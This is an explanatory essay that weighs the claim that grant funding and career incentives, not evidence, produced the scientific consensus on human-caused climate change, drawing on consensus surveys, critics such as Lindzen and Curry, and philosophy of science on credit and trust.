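# Can self-interest and funding explain the scientific consensus on climate change?

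## What climate scientists agree on and who pays them

Almost all climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming and that human greenhouse gas emissions are the main cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, has stated this more firmly in each report. In 2007 it said most of the warming was "very likely" due to human carbon dioxide, in 2013 it said "extremely likely", and in 2021 it called the human influence "unequivocal" (Monash Lens, 2021).

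The public is less sure than climate scientists are. In May 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 48% of Americans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, while 22% attributed it to natural patterns and 12% saw no solid evidence of warming, according to *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a US nonprofit. In another survey, from April 2026, 20% of Americans thought there was "a lot of disagreement" among scientists about whether warming was happening, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind*.

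Some critics accept that climate scientists agree but dispute the reason. They argue that these scientists depend on grants, mostly from governments, and that a scientist who found nothing to worry about would soon run short of money. This is the incentive critique, the argument that experts agree because of money, status or political power rather than evidence. Someone with no training in atmospheric physics may reasonably wonder whether it could be true. The answer depends a good deal on what the scientists agree about and how the money reaches them.

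### Four layers of claim

"Climate science" covers claims that rest on very different kinds of evidence:

- The core consensus rests on temperature records, measurements of gases in the air and laboratory physics.
- Researchers still debate many quantities, such as how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide eventually brings, or whether droughts in a particular region have become more common.
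- Estimates of damages (to harvests, health, property) take an amount of warming and add economics, plus guesses about how well people will adapt.
- Policy adds values to all of this, for instance how much people today should pay to spare people in 2100.

Findings about warming mostly don't depend on estimates of the damage it causes. Those estimates need an amount of warming as an input, but temperatures can be measured without them. If grant panels favoured frightening forecasts of crop failure, the published forecasts would be too gloomy and a policy based on them might be too strict, but the temperature record would not change.

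The core consensus could still be suspect, since the same panels and journals could distort several layers at once. But a critic who thinks so needs evidence about that consensus itself, and an exaggerated paper about crops doesn't provide it. Sound physics also doesn't establish that a damage estimate is accurate or that a carbon tax is good policy. People on every side treat evidence about one layer as evidence about another. In 2013 Barack Obama's Twitter account shared the finding that 97% of scientists agreed on man-made warming and added the word "dangerous", though the researchers had not measured agreement about danger.

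Two terms help separate what scientists have settled from what they still debate. The first, radiative forcing, is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by something such as added carbon dioxide, measured in watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs sunlight and sheds energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing infrared, so when people add more of it, less energy leaves than arrives, and the surface warms until the two match again. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of just under 4 watts per square metre.

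Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from such a doubling. It is harder to pin down than the forcing, because warming sets off further changes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas; melting ice exposes darker land and sea; clouds change in ways that researchers find hard to calculate. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Since each doubling adds about the same forcing, the eventual warming when the concentration goes from *C*₀ to *C* is roughly

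*S* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀)

where *S* is the sensitivity. Carbon dioxide has risen by about half since pre-industrial times, and log₂(1.5) is about 0.58. So the rise to date implies around 1.5 °C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide at the low end of the range, and 2.3 °C at the high end. That gap matters a great deal for planning, and researchers disagree about it in earnest, but neither end of it threatens the core consensus.

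### How researchers measured the agreement

The most famous count began with volunteers at Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics. They searched a database of journal articles for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change", and kept 11,944. Two raters read each abstract without seeing its authors, journal or date, and rated it on a seven-point scale. The scale ran from saying that humans cause most of the warming to saying that they cause less than half, with vaguer endorsements, "no position" and vaguer rejections in between. The raters at first disagreed on a third of their endorsement ratings. They still disagreed on 16% after comparing notes, and a third person settled those.

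Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) reported in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* that 66.4% of the abstracts took no position. Of the rest, 3,896 endorsed human-caused warming in some form, 78 rejected it and 40 called the cause uncertain, according to a breakdown by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Dividing 3,896 by the three groups' total of 4,014 gives the well-known 97.1%. The team also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Only 14% of those emailed replied, but among the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed the consensus.

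Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, applied the same scale to later work. They found 88,125 papers published since 2012, drew 3,000 at random and discarded 282 as not really about climate. Of the remaining 2,718, four rejected human-caused warming. The consensus was 99.85% when every paper that did not object was counted as part of it, and 99.53% when papers with no position were left out, as Cook's team had done. The researchers then searched for dissent using an algorithm that ranked all 88,125 papers by words it had identified as typical of the sceptical papers in the 2013 study, such as "cosmic" and "rays". The 1,000 highest-ranked papers included 28 sceptical ones.

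Researchers can also ask scientists directly what they think, rather than infer it from abstracts. For *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues invited 10,929 geoscientists at universities and research institutions to take a survey, and 2,780 replied. The team used publication records to confirm which of them were climate experts. Of the 153 confirmed experts, 98.7% (all but two) answered that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, as did everyone who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years. Agreement among all the geoscientists was lower, at 91.1%. Economic geologists, who study ores and fuels, were the most doubtful group, yet 84.1% of them agreed, up from 47% in a similar survey published in 2009, according to *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* from Louisiana State University,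 where Myers and Doran worked. About three in four of the people invited did not reply, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### Objections to the counts

In *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (2015), Legates, Soon and colleagues argued that the true figure in the 2013 study by Cook's team was 0.3%, not 97.1%. They counted only abstracts that endorsed the strict claim that humans caused most of the warming since 1950. A related comment, which Ikon London Magazine reprinted, accused the team of using three definitions of consensus interchangeably.

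The critics have a point about the definitions, because the 97.1% includes both abstracts that attribute most of the warming to humans and abstracts that mention a human contribution without giving its size. Cook's team replied on Skeptical Science that they used broader definitions on purpose, because the public doubts that humans are causing warming at all. But 0.3% is a poor estimate of agreement, because few abstracts give a human share. In the random sample that Lynas and colleagues drew, 19 abstracts explicitly made humans the primary cause and one explicitly put the human share below half. The strict rule therefore excludes nearly all of the dissent as well as nearly all of the consensus. Myers and colleagues address the objection better than any recount could, because they asked survey respondents directly whether the warming was "mostly" human.

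Papers that take no position are harder to classify. Lynas and colleagues count them as agreement, following the geologist James Powell's argument that papers on plate tectonics rarely affirm that continents move, so silence is to be expected in a settled field. *Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023), a critique by researchers at several Israeli institutions, objects that this reasoning is circular because it assumes the consensus that Lynas and colleagues set out to measure. The critique argues that the same data show only that agreement lies between 32% and 99.8%. (The lower figure should be 31%, because the numerator still includes 47 papers that Lynas and colleagues had discarded as off-topic.) The Israeli researchers don't believe the lower bound themselves, and call some degree of consensus plausible.

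They also picked 50 papers whose conclusions reject humans as the main cause of warming, and had two people rate the abstracts on the same scale. About 54% fell into the categories for implicit endorsement or no position. The researchers suspect that sceptical authors write mild abstracts to get past hostile referees.

This is a weakness in any count of abstracts, but a rough calculation suggests that it changes little. If raters catch only 46% of sceptical papers, the four found in the random sample imply about nine, or 0.3% of the 2,718. Allowing for sampling error, the figure might reach 0.8%. The calculation assumes that the 50 hand-picked papers are typical, and it leaves out papers that journals turned away or that nobody dared to write. The two raters in the Israeli test also gave the same score only 42% of the time, which is poor. But they rated only sceptical papers, so that figure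 may not hold for a random sample of the literature.

Other critics object to the raters. The economist Richard Tol, in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), faulted Cook's team for not testing whether some raters scored differently from others, and for not explaining how it kept them independent. But *24 errors*, a rebuttal of his criticisms, quotes Tol as having "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct". A guest author called the raters "conflicted political activists" in Watts Up With That?'s *Climate consensus research is the worst, most invalid research ever published* (2026). Cook and colleagues had acknowledged that their raters accepted the consensus and might have seen endorsements where there were none. However, scientists who rated their own papers saw endorsements that the volunteers had not, in more than half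 of the self-rated papers that the volunteers had marked as neutral or undecided.

The agreement is real and, among publishing specialists, nearly complete. That does not refute the incentive critique, which starts from the same fact. One would expect near-unanimity if the evidence were overwhelming, but also if dissent ended careers.

### How a grant reaches a scientist

A grant usually begins when an agency, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), announces a programme and invites proposals. Scientists write up what they want to study, how, and at what cost. Astronomers in one survey spent an average of 116 hours on an application, according to *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024). Other researchers then review the proposals, and the agency funds those it judges best. At the European Research Council, which funds basic research for the European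 Union, about 10% of applications for Advanced Grants succeed.

Grant money normally goes to the scientist's university or institute. Part of it pays for the project itself, including equipment, students, junior researchers and some of the lead scientist's salary. The share of salary that grants cover varies a lot. A tenured American professor typically gets nine months' pay from the university regardless of grants and uses grants to cover the summer, while a researcher at an institute with no teaching income may need grants for nearly all of their salary. The institution also receives overhead (agencies call it "indirect costs") for buildings, power and administration, so university managers have a stake in grants too.

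Carnehl and colleagues describe grants as upfront payments without contractible goals. The agency pays before anyone knows the result, and researchers don't get more money from the grant if they find that humans cause warming. If money does distort the science, it probably does so through the next application, when reviewers consider what the applicant has published and how good they think it is.

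Carnehl and colleagues point out that members of funding panels have an incentive to inflate the scores of proposals in their own field to win it more of the budget, and that the desire for citations can draw researchers to fields where citations are plentiful. Both incentives give climate scientists a reason to present their subject as important. I expect that to affect claims about damages and urgency first.

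It is less obvious whether they also distort the finding about what causes the warming, since an unanswered question about the cause would be a good reason to ask for money too.

US agencies reported spending about $4 billion on global change research in fiscal year 2023, the last year with a published total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)*. The figure is imprecise because each agency decides which of its spending to count.

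More recent budgets cover whole agencies. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to end funding for the climate-related offices of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress rejected most of the proposed deep cuts to science. The law that Trump signed in January 2026 left NOAA's funding roughly flat and trimmed that of NASA and the NSF (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). According to the American Geophysical Union (2026), it also kept NOAA's critical climate programmes and the existing overhead system. NOAA received $6.171 billion and NASA's science directorate $7.25 billion (Eos, *Science escapes largest cuts in latest budget bills*), but this money also pays for weather forecasts, planetary probes and much else.

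Outside the United States, the European Union's Horizon Europe programme has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027, covering all fields of research. Other large public funders include UK Research and Innovation, the German Research Foundation, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Scientists worked out the basic physics of the greenhouse effect before any of these budgets existed.

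### Motivated reasoning, fraud and publication bias

The more plausible versions of the incentive critique rely on motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. A researcher may check the instruments, code and arithmetic after an unwelcome result and find a mistake, but accept a welcome result that contains a similar one. The errors that remain then favour the conclusion the researcher wanted, even though nobody lied. Sceptics and scientists at oil companies are as prone to this as anyone else.

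A scientist has a conflict of interest whenever a personal stake, such as money or reputation, could sway their professional judgement, even if it never does. Fraud is different because it means knowingly fabricating or falsifying data. If climate scientists need grants, they have a conflict of interest, but that does not show that they got anything wrong.

Publication bias is a gap between all the results that researchers obtained and those that were published, which arises because authors or journals prefer some results to others. It is a property of a body of research rather than of a person. Even if every published paper is honest and accurate, the literature as a whole can mislead because dull or unwelcome results are missing.

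The psychologist Ziva Kunda, who set out the modern account of motivated reasoning in 1990, argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that looks reasonable to themselves and to others. Motivated reasoning is therefore easier where the evidence is thin or ambiguous. An economist who estimates crop losses in 2100 can choose among many defensible assumptions. Someone who measures how much infrared radiation carbon dioxide absorbs has far fewer choices, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Temperature records fall somewhere in between, because researchers must use judgement to correct them for moved stations and changed instruments.

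## The case that incentives produced the consensus

US President Dwight Eisenhower gave an early version of the incentive critique in his farewell address of January 1961, a few lines after his famous warning about a "military-industrial complex". He said research had become so costly that the federal government paid for or directed a growing share of it, and that "a government contract becomes virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He worried that the federal government might come to dominate the nation's scholars through jobs and project money, and that public policy might become captive to a "scientific-technological elite".

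Eisenhower was describing a risk, and he wasn't talking about the climate. Later critics argue that both of his fears came true in climate science and reinforced each other, because politicians pay scientists who alarm the public and an alarmed public then supports the politicians. PJ Media's opinion piece *Climate Inquisition Silenced a Generation of Scientists* (2025) blamed a "climate industrial complex" of academics, professional societies and politicians whose careers depend on fear. That phrase doesn't explain how these incentives would change a scientific finding, which Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to explain in detail.

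### From gratitude to fear

In *Climate Science*, Lindzen (2008) begins with the end of the Second World War. Radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb had shown what research could do, and the engineer Vannevar Bush argued in a 1945 report that more benefits would follow if the government simply supported basic science. According to Lindzen, scientists saw the money as thanks for their discoveries, so the way to get more funding was to make more discoveries.

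The government cut science budgets in the late 1960s, and Lindzen's impression is that scientists then came to see fear, of the Soviet Union or of cancer, as the real reason for their funding. When the Cold War ended they needed other fears, and the environment was one. Relying on fear reverses the reward for success, because scientists who would gain from people's gratitude for solving a problem instead lose their funding when the threat goes away. Fear also raises more money. A colleague at MIT told Lindzen that pulling a gun usually works better than appealing to people's gratitude.

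The next step in Lindzen's argument concerns overhead. Federal grants came with regulations, and universities hired administrators to handle them. The administrators were paid from grant overhead, so they wanted more and larger grants. Theoretical work is a poor way to get such grants because it is difficult and needs little equipment, whereas computer simulation needs expensive machines and large teams. Lindzen thinks this pushed climate science away from testing theories against observations and towards large, open-ended modelling programmes. He contrasts these with the US Air Force's earlier support for meteorology at MIT, where a whole group received five-year grants that officials renewed after a visit.

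Lindzen also argues that environmental activists could influence the organisations that speak for science without persuading their members. Professional societies, academies and government agencies all have small executive councils that can issue statements on behalf of thousands of scientists without asking them. With a couple of seats on a council, activists could block statements they disliked and, in time, trade their cooperation on other business for a statement they wanted. At the US National Academy of Sciences, he says, a candidate typically needs the support of more than 85% of a disciplinary section, but for over 20 years a temporary nominating group for the global environment let candidates bypass that vote. Members who entered this way could then veto candidates who disagreed with them.

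Lindzen makes a similar complaint about the IPCC. The public mostly knows its reports through the *Summary for Policymakers*, which he says government and activist representatives write with little input from scientists. In fact, scientists draft the summary, but governments do have a say over the wording because they approve it line by line.

### How the pressure could reach the data

These incentives would affect the core consensus only if they changed what scientists found. Lindzen's main suggestion is that researchers correct errors in one direction. Climate data nearly always contain errors, and researchers can introduce a bias by looking only for those whose removal moves the data towards the models. This is motivated reasoning, and it doesn't require anyone to fabricate data.

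One of Lindzen's examples is the Eocene, about 50 million years ago, when the poles were warm enough for a type of alligator to live on Spitsbergen. Early data suggested that the tropics were about 4 °C colder than now. Models with high carbon dioxide could not reproduce this pattern because they warmed all latitudes by similar amounts, and researchers spent years revising the tropical data until it no longer conflicted with the models. Lindzen gives a similar account of the last ice age. He accepts that the corrections in both cases were probably legitimate, but objects that researchers at first considered only corrections that brought the data closer to the models.

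Lindzen's Eocene example is weaker than it looks. Geochemists found that the fossil shells used for the cold tropical estimates had partly recrystallised in near-freezing water on the sea floor, which made the ancient surface water appear too cold. That error was real even if the geochemists were hoping to find it. Looking only for errors that made the water seem too cold would bias the results if errors in the opposite direction went uncorrected, but Lindzen doesn't identify any of those in the Eocene data.

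Lindzen's evidence on the treatment of dissenters is more direct, since much of it comes from his own experience. In 2001 he and two colleagues published satellite observations suggesting that high tropical clouds shrink as the sea surface warms, which lets more infrared escape to space. If this "iris effect" were strong enough, climate sensitivity would be far lower than models indicate. Journals usually print a criticism of a paper as a comment, with the authors' reply in the same issue. Lindzen says the journal's new editor instead ran a criticism as a separate article and the reply came out months later, by which time other scientists were calling the iris effect "discredited". He also says he negotiated for a year with an editor at the magazine *American Scientist*, who wanted him to find a co-author to explain why his article was wrong.

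These accounts come from one side of the editorial disputes, and an editor who thought the work was mistaken might have acted the same way. They do show how a dissenting paper can be published (as the iris paper was, after review by four referees) and still have little influence. Lindzen adds that some authors protect themselves by inserting a sentence supporting the accepted view. He cites a 2006 paper that linked the ice ages to changes in the Earth's orbit and included what he considers an irrelevant caveat about carbon dioxide.

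### The 2006 article and the replies to it

Lindzen had already made the argument for a general audience in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2006. A reader posted the text under *Open Thread on Lindzen Op-Ed in WSJ* (2006) on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. Lindzen described an "iron triangle" in which scientists make ambiguous statements, advocates exaggerate them, and policymakers respond by funding more research. As evidence, he cited the growth in US federal spending on climate research from a few hundred million dollars before 1990 to $1.7 billion.

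In the article Lindzen put more weight on intimidation than on money. He wrote that many scientists had been "cowed not merely by money but by fear". The Dutch meteorological institute had dismissed its research director, Henk Tennekes, after he questioned the basis for global warming, and two Italian professors had apparently lost their climate funding. Lindzen also accused scientific societies of a double standard, because they protested in 2005 when a Republican congressman demanded details of the climatologist Michael Mann's work, but kept quiet in 1992 when, by Lindzen's account, Senator Al Gore used two hearings to bully him and other dissenters.

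In the article, Lindzen also accepted the first half of the core consensus. He called three claims true: temperatures had risen by about a degree since the late 19th century, carbon dioxide had risen by about 30%, and carbon dioxide should contribute to future warming. He disputed the second half, denying that these facts establish human responsibility for the warming so far.

Scientists at RealClimate answered that there was no evidence alarm helps anyone win a grant, and that continuing uncertainty was the better way to attract funding. In another post, RealClimate contributors (2006) noted that the most alarmed scientists were asking for money for fuel efficiency and carbon-free energy, not for more climate research.

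Lindzen partly agrees with the point about uncertainty, since he also thinks that money goes to unsolved problems. Estimates of climate sensitivity fit his account quite well. The US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013, after more than three decades of research. But Lindzen also notes that progress sometimes slows because a problem is hard. His account fits the cause of the warming less well, because the IPCC became steadily more certain about it, even though continued doubt could have helped scientists get more funding. He could reply that a threat has to be certain enough to frighten people and uncertain enough to need study. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both growing certainty and persistent uncertainty is difficult to test.

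His remedy is to reduce science funding carefully. He expects many researchers to accept less money in return for more freedom and stability, others to leave, and the incentives to improve gradually.

### Fifteen places for bias to enter

Lindzen's argument depends heavily on his own experience. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, later published an attempt at a general framework, *Is the Government Buying Science or Support?* (Wojick and Michaels, 2015). It defines funding-induced bias as scientific activity in which the prospect of money influences the result to the funder's benefit. Other researchers call the tendency of research to favour its funder's interests a funding effect, and have mostly looked for it in company-sponsored work. Wojick and Michaels want them to look at government-funded work too.

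A government agency doesn't sell a product, so its interests are less obvious. Wojick and Michaels suggest that an agency may want research that protects an existing policy, justifies a new area of work or preserves the theory its programmes are based on. They think these motives vary between agencies. The National Science Foundation exists to fund research, so it has less reason to defend a policy, though it may still favour established theories.

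They list fifteen practices through which bias could enter, and illustrate them with allegations that other people have made about climate science. The practices fall roughly into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Examples from the climate debate |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Programmes with a biased focus; plans and calls for proposals with an agenda; biased review of proposals; biased selection by agency staff | US budgets that favour research on the carbon cycle over research on the sun |
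| Research | Models with biased assumptions; manipulation of data; refusal to share data with critics | Adjustments to past temperatures by NOAA and NASA |
| Publication | Biased review of articles; biased summaries of the literature; failure to report negative results | Selection of papers for IPCC reports and US national assessments |
| Publicity | Conjectures stated as facts; false confidence in tentative findings; exaggerated importance; further exaggeration in the press | Statements that the science is "settled" |
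| Renewal | More funding with an agenda, which starts the cycle again | New grants for researchers whose findings support US policy |

The practices can also amplify one another, which Wojick and Michaels call "cascading amplification". Congress funds an agency's research with a slant. The agency issues several slanted calls for proposals and picks several slanted projects under each. The projects produce slanted articles and press releases, journalists write several stories about each one, and the public hears the result many times. With invented but modest numbers, one budget decision could lead to five calls with ten projects each, three articles per project and four stories per article, for a total of 600 news stories.

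That multiplication would happen whether or not the findings were accurate. The important step for the core consensus is from a slanted project to a slanted article. An agency may choose to study carbon dioxide for political reasons, but the scientists it pays can still measure carbon dioxide correctly, in which case the cascade spreads a true finding. Bias in the choice of questions is more plausible than bias in the results, and it could do harm by leaving other explanations unexamined.

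Wojick and Michaels make "no specific allegations" of bias, and they say such bias often isn't dishonest, because scientists normally defend the theories they were trained in. They say that only systematic research could establish whether a cascade has happened in climate science. Their search for academic articles from 2010 to 2014 with "federal", "research" and "bias" in the title returned nothing. This supports their complaint that the subject is neglected, but it doesn't show whether the bias exists.

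Some of the tests they propose are good, such as counting words of hype that appear in press releases but not in the articles behind them. Others would be hard to interpret. They suggest that spending heavily on one hypothesis and lightly on its rival, as with carbon dioxide and the sun, might be evidence of bias. But a panel that had honestly concluded that the sun explains little of the recent warming would spend its money the same way. They also say that specific allegations may be the strongest evidence of bias, which seems to overrate them, since any argument with money at stake will produce allegations.

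### Curry on careers and consensus enforcement

The climatologist Judith Curry focuses more on careers. She chaired the School of Earth and Atmospheric Sciences at the Georgia Institute of Technology from 2002 to 2014 and is president of a forecasting consultancy, according to *Judith Curry*, a profile on DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate sceptics.

In *Is federal funding biasing climate research?*, Curry welcomed the Cato paper and described what counts as success at each level of the system. For a researcher at a large state university, success means grant money, which brings laboratory space, salary and promotion. At the most prestigious universities, she thinks, recognition from other scientists matters more. A programme manager at an agency succeeds by enlarging the programme and having results that make the news, and the agency succeeds by protecting its budget. People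 at every level therefore benefit from aligning themselves with politicians' current priorities.

Curry picked out nine of the fifteen practices as potentially the most important. They include all four at the funding stage, along with biased review of articles, biased summaries of the literature and exaggerated importance. She left out data manipulation and biased assumptions in models. So she is much more concerned with which work gets money and attention than with whether scientists tamper with results. Her remedy is also gentler than Lindzen's. She wants agencies to fund a broader range of research, including work that challenges the conclusions politicians prefer.

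Curry has also criticised academic careers in general, in comments on a survey of 270 scientists by the news site Vox. She wants universities to judge job candidates by the rigour of their work, not by "flash" papers in famous journals. The incentive to publish such papers affects every field, and rewarding surprising results doesn't obviously favour agreement.

A September 2025 post on her blog, Climate Etc.'s *Natural Selection of Bad Science. Part II* (2025), gives a technical example of a habit that careers might sustain. Climate scientists often average the results of many models and treat the average as the best estimate. Suppose each model's error has a part *b* that all the models share and an independent random part of typical size *σ*. The average of *n* models then has an error of

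*b* plus a random part of about *σ* / √*n*

Averaging more models shrinks the random error but leaves the shared error, *b*, unchanged. The blogger argues that this problem is well known and that scientists carry on anyway to protect their careers and prestige. If so, the published ranges for future warming may be too narrow. But the shared error could make the average too low as easily as too high, and the evidence that the Earth has already warmed doesn't come from averaging models.

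Curry has also used stronger language. In *Judith Curry*, Stossel (2023) quotes her as calling the agreement "a manufactured consensus" and saying that scientists exaggerate risks in pursuit of "fame and fortune". She spoke partly from experience, because journalists had loved her study that seemed to show a dramatic increase in hurricane intensity.

In September 2025 she focused on professional societies. She had helped write a US Energy Department report that questioned mainstream climate assessments, and the executive committee of the American Meteorological Society (AMS) had published a list of the report's "foundational flaws". Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, replied that the society had once worked to protect research budgets and now practised "climate activism and consensus enforcement", by which she meant insisting on the accepted answer instead of trying to find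 the right one. Like Lindzen, she objected that a small committee was speaking for the whole membership. Because the AMS also publishes leading climate journals, she found it hard not to expect bias from their editors, but she gave no example of an affected paper.

The episode fits poorly with the part of the critique about money. Curry warned the AMS that opposing the Trump administration put research budgets at risk. If she was right, the committee defended the consensus against its members' financial interest. Status could still explain this, because the members might care more about their standing among other scientists than about federal grants. But then a critic has to argue that status alone can sustain the consensus.

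### The argument as a list of premises

Put together, these authors' claims make an argument with five steps:

1. The people who fund climate research want it to conclude that human emissions are dangerously warming the planet.
2. Money and status go to scientists who supply that conclusion.
3. Scientists who dissent lose funding, struggle to publish or keep quiet, so they disappear from the apparent agreement.
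4. Scientists would therefore agree even if the conclusion were false.
5. So their agreement is not evidence that the conclusion is true.

The last step follows if the fourth is true, at least if "would agree" means that agreement would be just as likely whether the consensus were right or wrong. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The argument is weakest in the move to the fourth step, because rewards for agreement and penalties for dissent could both exist and still be too weak to create near-unanimity about something false.

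The strong version of the incentive critique holds that the core consensus itself is an artefact of incentives. Its proponents need all five steps to hold for the claim that humans are the main cause of the warming, which is narrower than the first premise's claim about danger. Lindzen comes closest to this position. He argues that once an issue becomes part of a political agenda, the desired position becomes a goal of research rather than its result, and he rejects the attribution of past warming to humans. The PJ Media writer would also need all five steps to explain away the core consensus as the work of a "climate industrial complex".

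In the weak version, incentives inflate how confident and how alarmed scientists sound. This version requires the second and third premises to be partly true, but it doesn't require the claim that scientists would agree regardless of the facts. Most of what Curry says about careers supports only the weak version, although the phrase "manufactured consensus" suggests a stronger one. Her response to the AMS also suggests a stronger version. The AMS had listed human activity as the primary cause of climate change among its robust conclusions, and she told the committee to go back and read the Energy Department report. Wojick and Michaels offer the first two premises as hypotheses to test and don't assert the fourth. Michaels called himself a "lukewarmer", someone who accepts that humans are warming the planet but expects the warming to be modest.

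A rough calculation shows that incentives must have had a much larger effect under the strong version than under the weak one. In the survey by Myers and colleagues, 151 of 153 confirmed climate experts said that the warming was mostly human-caused, a ratio of about 75 to 1. If experts free of any pressure would have split evenly, incentives must have removed, silenced or converted all but about one in 75 of the dissenters. Two dissenters is a small number to calculate from, but even if the true share of dissent were 5%, incentives must have removed, silenced or converted about 95% of them. Under the weak version, if 90% of experts would have agreed without any pressure and incentives removed four in five of the rest, a survey would find about 98% agreement. That figure would be inflated, but a large majority would still have reached the same conclusion on their own.

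## The case that evidence produced the consensus

The incentive critique holds only if scientists gain by agreeing with the majority. Some philosophers of science think ambition often encourages scientists to challenge the majority instead. Scientists get most of their credit for being first with something new, so a scientist who proved that carbon dioxide doesn't warm the planet would become famous, while one more paper confirming that it does adds little to a career.

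### Why a selfish scientist might dissent

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can analyse X-ray images or guess and build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the better method, they all use X-rays, and they never find the structure if only model-building could have revealed it.

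In a neighbouring country the chemists are "ruthless egoists" who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Kitcher assumes that everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to get the prize, so each egoist's chance of winning is

*p*(*n*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of people using a method and *p*(*n*) is the chance that it succeeds with that many people. As a method gets crowded, each person's chance falls, until a selfish chemist does better by switching to the less promising method.

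The same arithmetic applies to hypotheses. Suppose 100 researchers are competing for one prize. The popular hypothesis has a 90% chance of winning it for somebody and the neglected one has a 10% chance, however many people work on each. A researcher on the popular hypothesis compares staying with moving:

| Researchers on popular / neglected hypothesis | Chance of the prize if they stay | Chance if they move |
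|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 0.9 / 95 = 0.95% | 0.1 / 6 = 1.67% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.9 / 90 = 1.00% | 0.1 / 11 = 0.91% |

When only five people work on the neglected hypothesis, a selfish researcher who thinks it is probably wrong will join them anyway. Researchers keep joining until there are ten. Kitcher assumes the prize is the same for both groups, but overturning an accepted result may bring a bigger one. If that prize were ten times as large, even a hypothesis with a 2% chance of being right would attract about 17 of the 100 researchers.

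Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a similar case for science's habit of giving the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, even if others were close behind. He explained the habit as a way to spread researchers across projects for society's benefit. Grist, an environmental news site, published a blunter argument that two scientists might each raise their funding by 20% if they agreed to exaggerate the uncertainty, but one could gain 100% by showing that the other's work was bad and taking all the money.

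These arguments leave out penalties for dissent, which Lindzen and Curry consider important. If the prize in the example is worth $1 million and 95 people are working on the popular hypothesis, a researcher who switches away from it raises their expected winnings from about $9,500 to about $16,700. Losing one modest grant would cost more than the difference. A tenured professor might take the risk anyway, but a young researcher on a two-year contract probably wouldn't. Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise the right answer when somebody finds it, and a critic would say that in climate science the majority decides who was right.

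Kitcher acknowledged that some methods only work once enough people use them, so in a large community a scientist who switches alone achieves nothing, and everyone may keep using their current method. His remedy is for laboratory directors to switch and take their students with them. Building a climate model takes a large team, so this problem could well arise there. But checking a claim against existing data can take very few people, and Lindzen published the iris effect with only two colleagues.

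The argument also depends on what researchers know about each other. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project. When the scientists could all see what everyone else was doing, they divided themselves much as Kitcher and Strevens had predicted. When they could see only their neighbours, too many chose the easier project, and if they could see few enough neighbours, nobody worked on the harder one. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how credit can fail to prevent this crowding. The problem seems less serious for research on the cause of global warming, since any climate scientist can find out that few colleagues are working on natural explanations.

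A more worrying weakness is that credit goes to new findings rather than to checks of old ones. Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that rewarding whoever is first systematically discourages replication. An accepted result could survive because nobody gains much by repeating the work behind it. So the argument from credit gives a reason to expect some dissent in a healthy field, but it can't establish whether the rewards for dissent in climate science have outweighed the penalties.

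### Oreskes on why to trust a consensus

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, helped document the fossil fuel industry's campaign to spread doubt about climate change. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an excerpt from her 2019 book *Why Trust Science?*, she gives two reasons for trust, neither of which depends on scientists' ambition. Scientists spend their working lives studying the world and have a good record of explaining and predicting it, much as plumbers have a good record with pipes. Their claims also have to survive scrutiny by other scientists: reviewers, people who ask questions at conferences, and colleagues who try to build on a result and find that it doesn't hold up.

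This second reason allows for scientists who are "stupid, venal, corrupt, or incompetent". The process can still work if enough critics have different biases and everyone is heard. Oreskes therefore values diversity and mentions the IPCC's efforts to recruit authors of different nationalities, races and genders.

Oreskes doesn't dismiss concerns about money. She thinks an editor might reasonably send a study to an extra reviewer if an interested party paid for it. In *Naomi Oreskes, Why trust science?*, a review of her book, the philosopher Kuykendall (2022) goes further by imagining that scientists agreed second-hand smoke doesn't raise the risk of cancer, and had evidence for it, but all worked for tobacco companies. Kuykendall would distrust that agreement until researchers with other funders confirmed the finding.

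Lindzen could use the same example against climate science, because governments provide most of its funding, and authors from many countries may still depend on the same kind of funder. Oreskes's defenders can answer that governments don't all want the same conclusion. The governments that approve the IPCC's summaries line by line include Saudi Arabia, which would lose a lot of money if the world burned less oil.

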